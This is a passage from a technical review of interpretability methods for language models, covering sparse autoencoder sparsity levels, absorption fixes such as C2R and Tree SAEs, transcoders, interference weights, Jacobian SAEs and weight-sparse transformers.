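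An SAE with plenty of latents has the same shortage if its L0 is too low, because it can't use enough of them at once. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso built data from five concepts, each present 40% of the time, so the true L0 was 2. One concept was positively correlated with the other four. With L0 set to 2, the SAE recovered all five. With L0 set to 1.8, the latents for the other four concepts each picked up a piece of the correlated one, even though training had started from the correct solution. When the correlation was negative, those latents picked up a negative piece. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso expect this to be a particular problem in language, where most topics exclude each other. For example, a latent for French poetry might contain a meaningless negative amount of "Harry Potter".

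A larger version had 50 concepts and a true L0 of 11. With L0 set to 5, a trained SAE had a mean squared error of 2.73, while an SAE that the researchers built from the true concepts had 4.88. At that setting, training moves an SAE away from the true concepts, and choosing between SAEs by reconstruction error would favor the wrong one. This weakens the objection that Matryoshka SAEs explain two percentage points less variance, since that doesn't necessarily mean their latents are worse.

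Nobody knows the true L0 of a language model, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate it from the decoder. If each latent stands for one concept, an arbitrary activation vector should have almost no projection onto most latents' directions, because most concepts are absent from it. It will project more strongly onto directions that mix several concepts. They subtract the SAE's offset from a batch of b activation vectors, project the vectors onto every latent's direction, sort all the results from largest to smallest and take the one in position n × b. They choose n well above any plausible L0, so that this position falls among latents that should be inactive. They repeat this for SAEs trained at different L0s and look for the L0 that gives the lowest value.

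In the 50-concept data, the lowest value was at the true L0 of 11. For BatchTopK SAEs with 32,768 latents at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, the lowest value was at an L0 of about 200 to 250. Simple classifiers built on a few latents also worked best near that L0. Many published SAEs have an L0 below 100, so they are too sparse if the estimate is right.

The estimate is less clear-cut on some other layers. At layer 5 of Gemma-2-2B, the curve has a wide, shallow minimum, and the researchers base their estimate on the bend before it rises steeply at low L0. A whole SAE may not have one correct L0. At an L0 of 750, some latents seemed to become cleaner while others became more mixed, which suggests that different latents need different thresholds. The paper's main experiments don't report absorption or splitting rates, so they support a higher L0 more directly as a remedy for hedging than for absorption.

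Nested dictionaries may also cause hedging. The smallest dictionary in a Matryoshka SAE is narrow by design, so its loss rewards mixing features. In the dog example, the larger dictionary's loss partly corrects this, because a tilted dog latent adds some "labrador" to the reconstruction of every other dog and no latent can subtract it. If the two reconstruction losses are weighted equally, their sum is lowest at a tilt of about 7 degrees. The first-letter test wouldn't detect this tilt, because it checks for latents that fail to fire.

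### A penalty on similar latents

Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *C2R*, blame the faults on the way ordinary sparsity rules treat each input separately. Nothing in the loss registers that one latent represents "dog" on a labrador and a different latent represents it on the next input. Their method, Cross-sample Consistency Regularization, adds a penalty computed over a whole batch:

$$\mathcal{L}_{C^2R} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \rho_i^2 \left( \lVert Z_i \rVert_2 + \lVert Z_{j(i)} \rVert_2 \right).$$

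Here N is the number of latents, Z_i is the list of latent i's activations on every input in the batch, and j(i) is the latent whose decoder direction is most similar to latent i's. ρ_i is the cosine between those two directions, or zero if the cosine is negative. The norms are L2 norms, which behave differently from the L1 penalty.

In a batch of 100 inputs with 20 ordinary dogs and 5 labradors, separate latents have norms of √25 and √5, which add up to 7.24. With full absorption, the norms become √20 and √10, which add up to 7.63. Penalising the sum of norms therefore discourages the absorption that the L1 penalty encourages.

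The sum of norms doesn't oppose every degree of absorption, though. If the labrador latent takes over only a third of "dog", the sum is 7.07, lower than with no absorption at all. Jin and colleagues derive the general condition. Let A be the sum of the parent's squared activations on inputs without the child, B the child's sum of squares, and α the degree of absorption. The sum of norms pushes absorption down only when

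$$\alpha \ge \frac{1}{\sqrt{A/B} + 1}.$$

When A is 20 and B is 5, the threshold is one third. In trained SAEs, the condition held for 88.1% of the absorbing pairs checked. The factor ρ² covers part of the gap. Two directions at right angles have no penalty. Absorption pulls the labrador direction towards "dog" and raises ρ², which reaches ½ when absorption is complete.

Jin and colleagues trained SAEs with 65,536 latents at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, with an L0 of 100 and five random seeds for each design. They also tested OrtSAE, an earlier method that penalises similar decoder directions without using activation sizes. The KL score below measures how well the model's original predictions are preserved when the reconstruction replaces the original activations. A score of 1 means the predictions don't change, and 0 means they degrade as much as they do when the activations are set to zero.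 The ranges are 95% confidence intervals.

| Design | Absorption rate | Latents per first letter | KL score |
|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 0.191 ± 0.024 | 1.10 ± 0.07 | 0.9621 |
| Matryoshka | 0.036 ± 0.007 | 1.07 ± 0.04 | 0.9597 |
| OrtSAE | 0.082 ± 0.020 | 1.06 ± 0.02 | 0.9615 |
| C2R | 0.066 ± 0.019 | 1.04 ± 0.02 | 0.9628 |

C2R cut absorption by about two thirds with no loss in the KL score. The Matryoshka SAE's absorption is clearly lower than C2R's, although the paper's text describes C2R's as the best of the four. C2R's KL score is better than the Matryoshka SAE's by 0.003, a small gain given that its absorption is nearly twice as high. C2R's interval also overlaps OrtSAE's, so much of the benefit may come just from pushing directions apart. The differences in splitting are too small to rank the methods.

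Jin and colleagues got an absorption rate of 0.19 for the BatchTopK baseline, compared with 0.49 in Bussmann and colleagues' test of the same layer at an L0 of 40. The two groups used different training text, but Jin and colleagues also got 0.19 when they trained on Bussmann and colleagues' data set. Jin and colleagues' higher L0 probably explains most of the difference. This fits the claim that many SAEs are too sparse, and it means the largest improvements come from comparisons with a poorly tuned baseline.

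The ranking also varied between larger models. On Llama-3-8B, the absorption rate was 0.147 for BatchTopK, 0.041 for C2R and 0.035 for Matryoshka. On Qwen3-8B, C2R had the lowest rate at 0.002, but BatchTopK's was only 0.007, and all four designs had the same splitting score.

C2R assumes that similar directions are a sign of redundancy. Bricken and colleagues suspected instead that a model gives related concepts nearly the same direction. If they were right, C2R's penalty would push apart directions that belong close together. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that their method may suppress distinct features whose directions are moderately aligned. They also report that C2R's latents have the lowest average similarity to their nearest neighbours, but the penalty trains for this directly, so the result isn't independent evidence of better concepts.

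### An explicit tree

The most direct repair is to forbid absorption. *Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat and colleagues, 2026) arranges latents in levels and assigns a parent to each latent below the top level. If the parent is inactive, the SAE sets the child's activation to zero. A labrador latent assigned to the dog latent can't take over its role, because when the dog latent is inactive, the labrador latent is too, and the SAE reconstructs neither concept.

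This rule alone would allow meaningless families. Cao and colleagues found that a latent for time words such as "today" and "morning" was very weakly active whenever a latent for "Republican" and "Democrat" was active. The usual test checks only that the parent is active when the child is, so it would count politics as a kind of time. They therefore also require both latents' directions to align with the direction of the child's concept, which they estimate with a linear probe. Training encourages this through a nested loss like the Matryoshka SAE's, in which each level has to reconstruct the input together with the levels above it.

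Every few thousand training steps, the method adjusts the tree by moving children that have been inactive for 10 million tokens to parents with a lot of remaining error per child.

Cao and colleagues tested SAEs with about 24,000 latents at layer 5 of GPT-2 small, with L0s from 32 to 80. Tree and Matryoshka SAEs had similar rates of absorption and splitting, both well below those of TopK SAEs. The Tree SAE also reconstructed activations more accurately than the Matryoshka and TopK SAEs, so a built-in hierarchy doesn't have to reduce accuracy. Its parent and child latents were related in meaning more often than the parent-child pairs found in other SAEs.

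The main drawback is dead latents. In one run, moving idle children reduced their share at one level from 8% to almost zero, but the paper still lists a high number of dead latents as a limitation and attributes this to the rigid structure. Some pairs also fail the second condition even after training.

A tree may also not match how concepts are related. Each latent has only one parent, but "short" is both an adjective and a word that starts with S. If its latent sits under "adjective", the activation rule doesn't stop it from absorbing "starts with S". The rule also causes errors when a child concept sometimes occurs without its parent, because the SAE must then either activate the parent wrongly or leave the child out.

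### What the repairs leave out

These results support the claim that much of the absorption in published SAEs comes from choices about width, L0 and loss. The evidence is weaker for splitting, since the measured differences were small when L0 was 100. The results also rely heavily on first letters, where the hierarchy is known and strict. The repaired dictionaries still depend on training details. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) notes that Matryoshka training doesn't guarantee the same features across training runs or sparsity levels.

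A deeper limitation is that none of the repairs accounts for how later layers use the features. If someone kept the first 12 layers of Gemma-2-2B and replaced all the later ones with random weights, the activations at layer 12 would stay the same, and so would every loss described above. Each method would therefore return the same dictionary, even though the model could no longer do anything sensible with the concepts in it. The preference for "dog" over "dog that isn't a labrador" comes from the researchers' assumptions, such as that general concepts should help reconstruct many inputs or that the directions of concepts should be far apart.

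A defender of SAEs can reply that a good dictionary can be learned without reference to the model's computation. Later layers get all their information about the input through the residual stream, so an accurate description of its activations covers everything they could use. Researchers can find candidate concepts in one step and test whether the model uses them in another. Because the steps are separate, the label gains independent evidence if ablating a latent has the effect we would expect from it. The next-word predictions of Bricken and colleagues' latents are evidence of this kind. A dictionary that isn't tailored to one computation can also be used to study many.

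The evidence for this reply is mixed. In one test, researchers train a classifier on biased data, such as data in which all the nurses are female, then ablate the latents that carry gender to see whether this reduces the bias. In Jin and colleagues' experiments, the Matryoshka SAE scored 0.117 and C2R 0.105, while BatchTopK scored 0.035. The methods with less absorption thus had latents that isolated information better. But the researchers trained the classifier themselves, so the result doesn't show how the model's own later layers use the information.

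RAVEL, a benchmark that intervenes on the model, comes closer. It tests, for instance, whether changing a few latents can change the country the model assigns to a city without changing the language it assigns. C2R did about as well as BatchTopK on RAVEL, despite having much less absorption.

The reply is most convincing where the activations provide evidence for one set of concepts over another. In a strict hierarchy, separate latents and absorbed ones reconstruct the inputs equally well, so the activations don't provide that evidence. The repairs are designed to produce separate latents in every case. This is right for a model whose later layers respond to dogs in general, but the repairs would produce the same dictionary for a model with separate mechanisms for labradors.

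## The case for penalising connections between learned features

Some interpretability researchers think it is a basic mistake to look for features without considering how later layers use them. Activations contain a lot of structure from the training data that later layers don't use, and an SAE trained on one layer in isolation may capture that structure instead of the model's own computation.

### What the activations leave out

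A very small network shows the problem. Suppose an MLP takes a single number x between 0 and 10 and combines ten neurons to approximate x²:

$$x^2 \approx \text{ReLU}(x) + 2\,\text{ReLU}(x-1) + 2\,\text{ReLU}(x-2) + \dots + 2\,\text{ReLU}(x-9)$$

At x = 3, the first three neurons have activations of 3, 2 and 1 and the rest are off, so the output is 3 + 4 + 2 = 9. The output equals x² at every whole number and is never more than ¼ off in between. The rest of the network uses only one direction in the ten-dimensional activation space, the one given by the output weights 1, 2, 2 and so on.

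The training objective of an SAE trained on the ten activations does not favour that direction. The activation vectors lie along a bent line, and the SAE would probably learn separate latents for different stretches of it, such as one for x between 3 and 4. In a network this small, we could find the direction by reading the output weights. A real layer may compute thousands of functions with overlapping sets of neurons, which makes the important directions much harder to find.

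One reply is that the mismatch may be harmless, because the purpose of a dictionary is to translate the computation into terms that people understand. A latent for "French law" does that even if the model handles languages and topics separately. Researchers could learn how later layers respond to French by adding up the effects of all the French latents. Likewise, they would find the x² direction by looking at what the next layer does with the latents.

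But this reply defends individual neurons equally well. Neurons describe the activations with no reconstruction error, and someone who studied the later layers closely enough could recover the model's features from them too. SAE latents are usually easier for people to read, which matters a lot for learning what information a layer holds but less for tracing circuits, where a good dictionary should save us the work of adding up latents.

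The number of connections shows how much of that work is left. In the earlier example of ten languages and ten topics, suppose the next layer has one unit for each of the 20 concepts. Separate latents need 20 connections to that layer. An SAE with 100 combined latents needs 200, because each latent connects to a language unit and a topic unit. If the next layer instead has 100 units, one for each combination, the combined latents need only 100 connections and the separate ones need 200. Counting connections therefore lets us distinguish two models that we couldn't tell apart from activations alone.

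### Transcoders

Transcoders bring in some of the missing information. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, start from the difficulty of following a feature through an MLP. An SAE feature is typically a combination of a huge number of neurons, each with its own nonlinearity, so the resulting circuit is either enormous or valid only for one input. Their solution is to replace the MLP, f, with a wider one that has few active latents:

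$$z = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad f(x) \approx W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Transcoders are trained to predict the MLP's output, so their latents have to account for what the MLP does. *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (2025) criticises SAEs for compressing activations without modelling the MLP's function. It reports that skip transcoders, which add a direct linear path from input to output, give a better trade-off between interpretability and damage to the model's predictions.

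The original objection still partly applies to transcoders, because their training also rewards having few active latents. If an MLP only rotated its input, a transcoder would still assign latents to whatever patterns the data contained. Its training would also favour latents that combine a language with a topic, as an SAE's does.

Transcoders make connections between layers easy to calculate. Suppose latent s in one layer writes the direction d to the residual stream, and latent t in a later layer reads along the direction e. The direct connection between them is a single number, the dot product e · d, called a virtual weight. This is attractive because, as *Circuit Insights* (2025) describes, part of each latent's response depends only on the transcoders' weights, so researchers can study it without running the model on any particular input. In principle, they could draw one map of the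 whole model.

In practice, almost every pair of latents has a non-zero virtual weight. The loss for an ordinary transcoder has no term for how its latents align with those in the next layer. Gao and colleagues object that the path from one transcoder to the next is just a decoder followed by an encoder, which leaves dense connections between concepts we would expect to have few real relationships.

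*Circuit Tracing* builds its graphs from cross-layer transcoders, whose latents read from one layer and can write to the outputs of every later MLP. Only about a hundred latents are active per token, but the graph for even a short prompt can have millions of edges. Pruning removes about 90% of the nodes and loses 20% of the behaviour explained, but the pruned graph often still has tens of thousands of edges.

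### Interference weights

Better latents alone would not remove these connections, because overlapping directions connect unrelated concepts even when every direction is correct, as in the example of three arrows at 120 degrees. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) studied this effect in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* by training small networks to pass 100 features through 20 dimensions and recover them. Each network needs only 100 connections, one from each feature to itself, but has 10,000 virtual weights.

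A second network trained from a different random start also had clearly positive useful weights, but its interference weights were unrelated to those in the first. This suggests that interference weights result from how each network happened to arrange its features.

Interference weights can't always be removed by deleting every weight below some threshold. In a more realistic toy model, where the network has to reproduce a sparse set of connections between 128 features using 16 dimensions, interference weights and useful weights overlap in size. In a note they describe as very preliminary, Olah and colleagues propose removing a weight and measuring how the model's loss changes, since removing a useful weight makes predictions worse. But a dictionary of 10 million latents has up to 100 trillion pairs, too many to test one by one.

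*Matryoshka attribution* (2026) ranks the weights in a similar toy model by learning which ones to keep, and judges the ranking by the loss after deleting all weights ranked below a cut-off. At some cut-offs, the pruned model has a lower loss than the original. This supports the idea that some connections are harmful, at least in a model with only 16,384 connections.

The usual workaround for large models is to study one prompt at a time. An edge in a *Circuit Tracing* graph is the virtual weight multiplied by the earlier latent's activation, so inactive latents contribute nothing. This avoids much of the interference, but the graph explains only that prompt. Another approach keeps the global map and gives more weight to connections between latents that are often active together. As *Circuit Insights* notes, the adjusted map can differ a lot from the original weights, and it depends on which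 texts the researchers used to count co-occurrences.

Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) provide the clearest evidence from a trained language model in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*. They trained a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters, fitted a transcoder to its MLP, and wrote out all of the about 331 million virtual weights between tokens, positions, latents and outputs.

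In the word "ACETYLCHOLINE", for example, the token "E" follows the token "IN". The largest direct weight from "IN" to any output token promotes "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data, so the weight makes the prediction worse whenever it affects the output. A badly trained transcoder can't be the cause, because the weight links an input token directly to an output token.

Large weights are sometimes informative. A latent for Chinese text had its largest weights on pieces of Chinese characters, as expected. To find the weights that matter, Turner and colleagues estimated how much each one changes the model's output probabilities. Deleting the 70% with the least estimated effect raised the loss by only about 0.01 nats (the natural-logarithm unit of prediction loss).

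That still leaves about 100 million weights, more than 30 times the number of parameters in the original model. A stricter filter might remove more, since Turner and colleagues estimate that 2.4% of the weights account for 90% of the total benefit. But this estimate is the sum of the effects of deleting weights one at a time, and deleting many together could do more damage. Nearly half of the weights in a random sample lowered the loss on average. They suspect that no method of filtering will produce a really sparse model with these latents, and that the best hope is to find different latents.

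### The Jacobian penalty

Farnik and colleagues look for different latents by making sparse connections part of the training objective. They compare the ideal to a computer program, where a function with five arguments is fairly easy to reason about but one with 32,000 is nearly impossible, even if every argument has a clear name. They also want a method that, unlike most methods for finding circuits, doesn't require someone to choose a task first.

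A Jacobian SAE is a pair of TopK SAEs trained together, one on an MLP's input x and the other on its output y. The function between their latents is

$$f_s = e_y \circ f \circ d_x \circ \tau_k ,$$

which reads from right to left. First τ_k keeps the k largest input latents, then the first SAE's decoder d_x turns them into an activation vector. The MLP f processes this vector, and the second SAE's encoder e_y turns the result into output latents.

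The Jacobian J is the table of slopes of this function. Its entry J_ij is the rate at which output latent i changes as input latent j increases. If the slope is zero, a small change in the input latent has no effect on the output latent. The loss adds the absolute values of all the slopes to the two reconstruction errors:

$$\mathcal{L} = \text{MSE}(x,\hat{x}) + \text{MSE}(y,\hat{y}) + \frac{\lambda}{k^2}\sum_{i,j}\lvert J_{ij}\rvert .$$

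When λ is zero, this objective trains two ordinary SAEs. Raising λ pushes the SAEs towards latents with fewer strong connections. The SAEs use TopK, so they don't need a separate penalty on activations.

For example, the matrix from the first section connects two neurons to two others with weights of 2, −1, −1 and 2. If each latent stands for one neuron, the absolute values of the slopes sum to 6. If the latents instead stand for "both neurons rise together" and "one rises as the other falls", the only non-zero slopes are 1 and 3, which sum to 4. The penalty therefore favours the second set, which also has half as many connections. Both sets can reconstruct the activations perfectly, so reconstruction error could not be used to choose between them.

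Farnik and colleagues also rescale every decoder direction to length one after each training step. Without a rule like this, training could shrink the slopes by making the input SAE's activations larger and its decoder directions shorter, which would lower the penalty without removing any connections.

### Why the calculation is affordable

With about 32,000 latents on each side, the full Jacobian has about a billion entries for each token, or a trillion for a batch of a thousand tokens.

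TopK makes the table of slopes manageable because only k latents are active on each side. At most k² slopes can be non-zero on any token. When k is 32, that is 1,024 slopes, about a millionth of the full table. The function begins with τ_k to enforce this limit. The input already has only k active latents, so τ_k doesn't change their values, but it sets the slope for every inactive latent to zero. Without it, the table would include the effects of switching on extra latents, which a TopK SAE cannot do.

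Even 1,024 slopes would be slow to compute with standard software, which would need a separate backward pass through the network for each active output latent. Farnik and colleagues derived a direct formula instead:

$$J = W_y^{\text{enc}}\,W_2\;\text{diag}(\phi')\;W_1\,W_x^{\text{dec}} .$$

The formula includes only the rows and columns for active latents, and it again reads from right to left. The decoder converts a change in the input latents into a change in the activation vector. The MLP's first weight matrix, W₁, passes this change to the neurons. Each neuron multiplies the change it receives by φ′, the slope of its activation function at its current input. W₂ and the second encoder then convert the result into a change in the output latents.

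During training, the MLP receives the true activations, not the first SAE's reconstruction. In an earlier version it received the reconstruction, so every change in the first SAE altered the data for the second, which made training unstable.

Training a pair of Jacobian SAEs on the 70-million-parameter Pythia language model took 72 minutes on average, compared with 33 minutes for a single ordinary SAE. Training two ordinary SAEs would take about 66 minutes, so the penalty adds less than 10% to the training time.

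### Results on Pythia

The main experiments used Pythia models with 70, 160 and 410 million parameters, and each SAE had 32 active latents. Since the slopes between active latents are never exactly zero, Farnik and colleagues counted how many exceeded thresholds such as 0.01. Jacobian SAEs had far fewer large slopes than ordinary SAEs.

The penalty's effect on reconstruction and predictions depends on λ. With a small λ, the SAEs behave much like ordinary ones. For Pythia-410m, the best balance was at about 0.5, where the Jacobian was much sparser and replacing the activations with their reconstructions damaged the model's predictions only slightly more than it did with ordinary SAEs. For Pythia-70m, the best value was about 1. Above 1, reconstruction and predictions both got clearly worse. Nearly all of the damage was in the output SAE, and the researchers couldn't explain why.

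The latents also stayed about as interpretable as before. To test this, a language model reads texts that activate a latent and writes an explanation. In a separate prompt, a model then uses the explanation to judge whether the highlighted words in new texts activate the latent. Jacobian and ordinary SAEs had very similar scores. But the scores rate latents one at a time, so they are little evidence of whether the connections between them make sense. Farnik and colleagues looked at some of the most strongly connected pairs and found them generally interpretable, but they consider a proper study of the pairs an open problem.

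A slope describes only the effect of a small change, so a connection with a slope of zero might still matter if the input latent changed a lot. One test reduced input latents by 1, a large change given that the median activation was 2.5. In 97.7% of pairs, the slope almost exactly predicted the size of the change in the output latent. Among 10,000 pairs examined more closely, the relationship was a straight line in 88%, and in another 10% it stayed flat up to a threshold and then rose.

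The 97.7% figure is not very impressive because the penalty makes most slopes very small, and unconnected pairs easily pass a test that predicts no change. Most of the failures were pairs with a slope near zero where the output latent changed a lot, often because the input latent was close to a threshold. These are real connections that the penalty doesn't count. They make up only about 2% of the pairs tested, but they could be a much larger share of the important connections.

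The test also changed only one latent at a time, so it could miss cases where two latents each have little effect alone but a large effect together, for instance if either one is enough to keep an output latent active. Still, the result shows that the slope is a good approximation for most pairs of input and output latents, and Jacobians were sparser in trained models than in randomly re-initialised ones.

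### What the penalty doesn't cover

The penalty applies to each token separately, so it doesn't count the connections in the whole dictionary. In the example of languages and topics, suppose the output SAE has separate latents for French and law, and the MLP passes both concepts on unchanged. On a text about French law, separate input latents have two slopes of 1, for a total of 2. The direction of a combined "French law" latent has length one and lies halfway between the two concepts, so its two slopes are about 0.71 each, for a total of 1.41. The penalty is lower for the combined latent, even though a dictionary of such latents needs 200 connections instead of 20.

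This example is simplified, since in a real MLP the slopes also depend on how the neurons respond. But it shows that a small Jacobian on every token doesn't guarantee a simple map of the model. The argument for counting connections is strongest when the count covers all inputs, which the Jacobian penalty only approximates.

Farnik and colleagues list several other limits. The method covers one MLP at a time and doesn't trace circuits through a whole model. They derived their formula for the kind of MLP used in GPT-2, but expect it to be fairly easy to extend to the gated MLPs in most recent language models, which multiply two sets of neuron outputs together. The implementation relies on TopK, which can produce latents that are active on a large share of tokens. Because no slope is exactly zero, anyone drawing a circuit has to decide which connections are small enough to ignore.

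"Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders" doesn't compare its method numerically with transcoders, on the grounds that the two are used to study different questions. A transcoder latent represents a piece of computation inside the MLP, while a Jacobian SAE links each feature in the MLP's output to the input features that produced it.

### Extending the idea to more layers

Fillingham, Gordon and colleagues (2025) ran an independent test in *SCALAR*. They trained pairs of SAEs on a four-layer transformer with 216,000 parameters, which predicts Shakespeare's plays one character at a time. For each pair, they removed more and more of the connections, starting with the least important, and measured at each stage how far the model's predictions had moved from the original. The pair's score is the sum of these shifts, so lower is better.

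Jacobian SAEs did better than ordinary TopK SAEs on the two middle layers, by 24.5% and 9.6%, but worse on the first and last. Over all four layers combined, the improvement was 8.5%. On the first layer, their score was about seven times as high as that of TopK SAEs, probably because λ was badly tuned there, though both scores were tiny compared with those for other layers. These gains are much smaller than the drop in large slopes on Pythia would suggest. However, the model is very small, and the score also reflects how well the SAEs reconstruct activations.

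Transformers usually normalise activations before the MLP. Every output of this step depends on every input, so the efficient formula takes much more computation. In the test, Fillingham and colleagues had to replace normalisation with a function that handles each number separately. They still couldn't train Jacobian SAEs effectively across a whole transformer block, which includes attention.

The Staircase SAE is an alternative that does not penalise connections. The SAE for each layer includes all the latents from earlier layers and adds a new group. If a concept passes through several layers unchanged, the same latent can represent it throughout, so there is no need for connections between slightly different versions of that latent. At a given layer, 55–75% of the active latents came from earlier groups.

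The headline result for Staircase SAEs is a 63% improvement over TopK SAEs across transformer blocks, but this uses a relative score that divides the damage by the number of possible connections. Staircase SAEs get wider with each layer, so they have many more possible connections, with 20 times as many in the last block. Their raw score there was more than twice as bad as the TopK SAEs', but dividing it by 20 turns this into an 89% improvement.

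The raw score was 29% worse when summed over all blocks. It seems more relevant than the relative score to someone reading a circuit, who has to follow the connections that matter and isn't helped by a long list of unused ones. However, Staircase SAEs had a 19% better raw total across the MLP parts of the blocks alone. On GPT-2 small they improved the relative score by 39%, and human evaluators found their latents about as interpretable as those of TopK SAEs.

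*Sparsely-connected Cross-layer Transcoders*, a post about early-stage work, limits connections more directly by training cross-layer transcoders in which each latent depends on only a few latents in earlier layers. Turner and colleagues describe the method as masking virtual weights during training. A masked connection is missing on every token, so the method limits connections across the whole dictionary, unlike the Jacobian penalty. It also covers more than one MLP. The post calls the first results moderately encouraging. The latents and connections often seem interpretable, but allowing fewer connections makes the reconstruction less accurate.

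Memory is also a problem here because there are so many pairs of latents. A proposal discussed with the post is to run an ordinary transcoder first and calculate the sparse connections only for the latents it activates. This needs little memory, but the sparse version can no longer run on its own, because the ordinary transcoder's dense connections still determine which latents fire. The few remaining connections help explain only how strongly each latent fires.

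## The case for training models with sparse weights

Every method so far is an attempt to better describe a dense model that has already been trained. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI instead train transformers in which most weights are exactly zero, in the hope that people can interpret the few remaining connections directly.

One objection to circuits built from SAE or transcoder latents is that they skip over computations that researchers only partly understand. Such a circuit may reflect how researchers chose to describe the model as well as the model's mechanism. A weight-sparse model's circuits consist of its own neurons, channels and weights, so researchers don't need to train a second network, and there is no reconstruction error.

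### Why scarce weights discourage mixing

Spreading a concept over several channels takes more weights than giving it a channel of its own. Suppose one layer passes two concepts to the next, where five neurons respond to each. If each concept has its own residual channel, the first layer needs 2 weights to write them and the next layer needs 10 to read them. If one concept is instead represented by both channels rising together, and the other by one rising as the other falls, each write and each read takes two weights, so the total goes from 12 to 24. A dense model has no penalty for using the extra 12 weights, but if the number of nonzero weights is fixed, they have to be taken from other computations.

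Limiting the number of non-zero weights also weakens the original reason for superposition, a shortage of dimensions. Gao and colleagues apply the limit to every part of the model, including the table that turns tokens into vectors, so they can add channels without adding non-zero weights. Storing three concepts as vectors 120 degrees apart in two channels takes at least five non-zero numbers, since only one vector can lie along a channel, while giving each concept its own channel takes only three.

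OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) describes training a network with many more neurons than usual, each with only a few dozen connections, in the hope that it will keep concepts separate. The extra neurons and limited connections both discourage mixing, but neither prevents it. In harder tasks, the team found concepts spread over several nodes that also have other functions.

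### Training under a weight budget

The models resemble GPT-2, and most have eight layers and 2,048 residual channels. They learn to predict Python code written by OpenAI's GPT-4 models. Part of this code is deliberately simple and repetitive, so that circuits might appear in small models.

In each training step, AdamW, a standard optimiser, first adjusts all the weights. The training program then keeps the weights with the largest absolute values in each matrix and sets the rest to zero. Every matrix keeps the same fraction of its weights. If that fraction is half, the weights 0.9, −0.5, 0.3 and 0.1 become 0.9, −0.5, 0 and 0.

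The zeroed weights still receive gradients, so they can come back. But each restarts from zero and stays nonzero only if a single update makes it larger than a weight that would otherwise have been kept. This makes the choice of connections hard to revise late in training, and Gao and colleagues suspect that their method doesn't search the possible patterns of connections as well as it could.

This is why they begin with a dense model and steadily reduce the number of non-zero weights, L0, over the first half of training, or the first 80% for their largest and sparsest models. In the sparsest, about 1 weight in 1,000 remains. Sparser models also need larger steps, so the learning rate includes a factor of 1/√L0. Without this factor, reducing L0 gradually brought no benefit. The team also tried replacing the hard cut with a smooth approximation to an L0 penalty, but the loss was slightly higher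 at every level of sparsity.

The method combines weight sparsity with a mild form of feature sparsity. At each node location, the models keep only the quarter of activations with the largest absolute values. This rule applies to each layer's inputs and outputs, but not to the residual stream itself. Some activation sparsity improved the results, but too much made them worse.

The budget excludes a table that adjusts the prediction for the next token using only the current one. With a vocabulary of 2,048 tokens, the table has about 4.2 million entries, more than the whole budget of the smaller models. The exemption seems reasonable because each entry concerns one pair of tokens and is therefore easy to understand. The table also means that the sparse weights don't need to encode common pairs.

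In *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, Sheng and Fu (2026) applied the same rule to a transformer of about 416 million parameters that predicts steps in formal proofs. They used much milder sparsity, from 25% to 90% zeros.

### Finding a circuit by learning a mask

A model with a million non-zero weights is still too big to read, so Gao and colleagues look for the part that performs one task. They wrote 20 tasks in which the model chooses between two ways to continue a piece of Python code. In one, it must close a string with the kind of quote mark that opened it. In another, it must tell from an earlier line whether a variable is a set or a string, and continue with ".add" or "+=" accordingly.

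For each task, they attach a switch to every node and let training decide which switches stay on. Node i has an adjustable number τ_i, and its activation x_i becomes

$$x_i \;\to\; H(\tau_i)\,x_i + \bigl(1 - H(\tau_i)\bigr)\,\bar{x}_i ,$$

where H is 1 when τ_i is positive and 0 when it is negative. A node that is on works normally. A node that is off stays at x̄_i, its average activation over the training data, whatever the input. The same switches apply to every prompt and every token. The model's weights don't change, and the switches learn to minimise

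$$\text{task loss} + c \times \text{number of nodes kept}.$$

The constant c is the penalty for each node in the circuit. The team's search for a good value starts at 0.0001, where removing a node is worthwhile if doing so raises the task loss by less than 0.0001.

A small change in τ_i usually has no effect because the switch only flips at zero, so an ordinary gradient would be zero almost everywhere. The training program therefore computes the output with the real switches but uses the slope of a smooth S-shaped curve to work out how to adjust τ_i. This method finds much smaller circuits than ranking the nodes by their estimated effect on the task and keeping the top ones.

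After training, the program varies the number of nodes until the circuit just reaches a target loss, normally 0.15. A model that always gave the right token a probability of 86% would have this loss, and one that split its probability evenly between the two options would have a loss of 0.69. The circuit's size is the number of edges between the remaining nodes. Gao and colleagues prune nodes because the computation is simpler, although pruning edges would be more natural.

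Finding small circuits also takes a lot of tuning. For each pair of model and task, an automated search runs pruning 256 times with different settings, and the early results are poor. The team also rescales and shifts the circuit's output scores before measuring its loss, because pruned models tend to be overconfident or underconfident. They say it is unclear whether this correction is justified in general.

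### Smaller circuits at equal loss

Gao and colleagues compared a sparse model with a dense one that predicts Python about equally well. On average across the tasks, the sparse model's circuits had about one-sixteenth as many edges. The ratio was roughly the same for both rough and very accurate circuits, although accurate circuits need more edges in both models. Removing a task's circuit from the full sparse model badly damaged its performance on that task.

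Part of the factor of 16 follows from the definition of an edge. If a circuit keeps ten channels and ten neurons that read them, a dense model has 100 edges between them, while a sparse model might have 10. The sparse circuit would count as ten times smaller even if both models used the same nodes in the same way. Anyone tracing a sparse circuit has far fewer connections to follow, but the result doesn't show that the concepts are 16 times better separated.

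At equal capability, sparse models still had smaller circuits than dense models. This wasn't guaranteed, because a sparse model could have made up for its missing connections by sending information through many more nodes, which would have made its circuits large again.

The researchers then varied the size of the models, with budgets from 0.9 million to 14.8 million non-zero weights and up to about a billion total weights, including zeros.

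| Change | Prediction of Python | Circuits |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer non-zero weights, same total | Worse | Smaller |
| More weights in total, same number non-zero | Better | Smaller |
| More training text | Better | Usually larger |

The first row shows the expected trade-off. The second is more encouraging, because widening the model improves both its predictions and its circuits. Doubling the width roughly quadruples the places where a weight could go and doubles the number of neurons, so the same number of nonzero weights gives each neuron half as many connections. The last row shows that good training doesn't necessarily produce small circuits, since further training improved the predictions but made the circuits worse.

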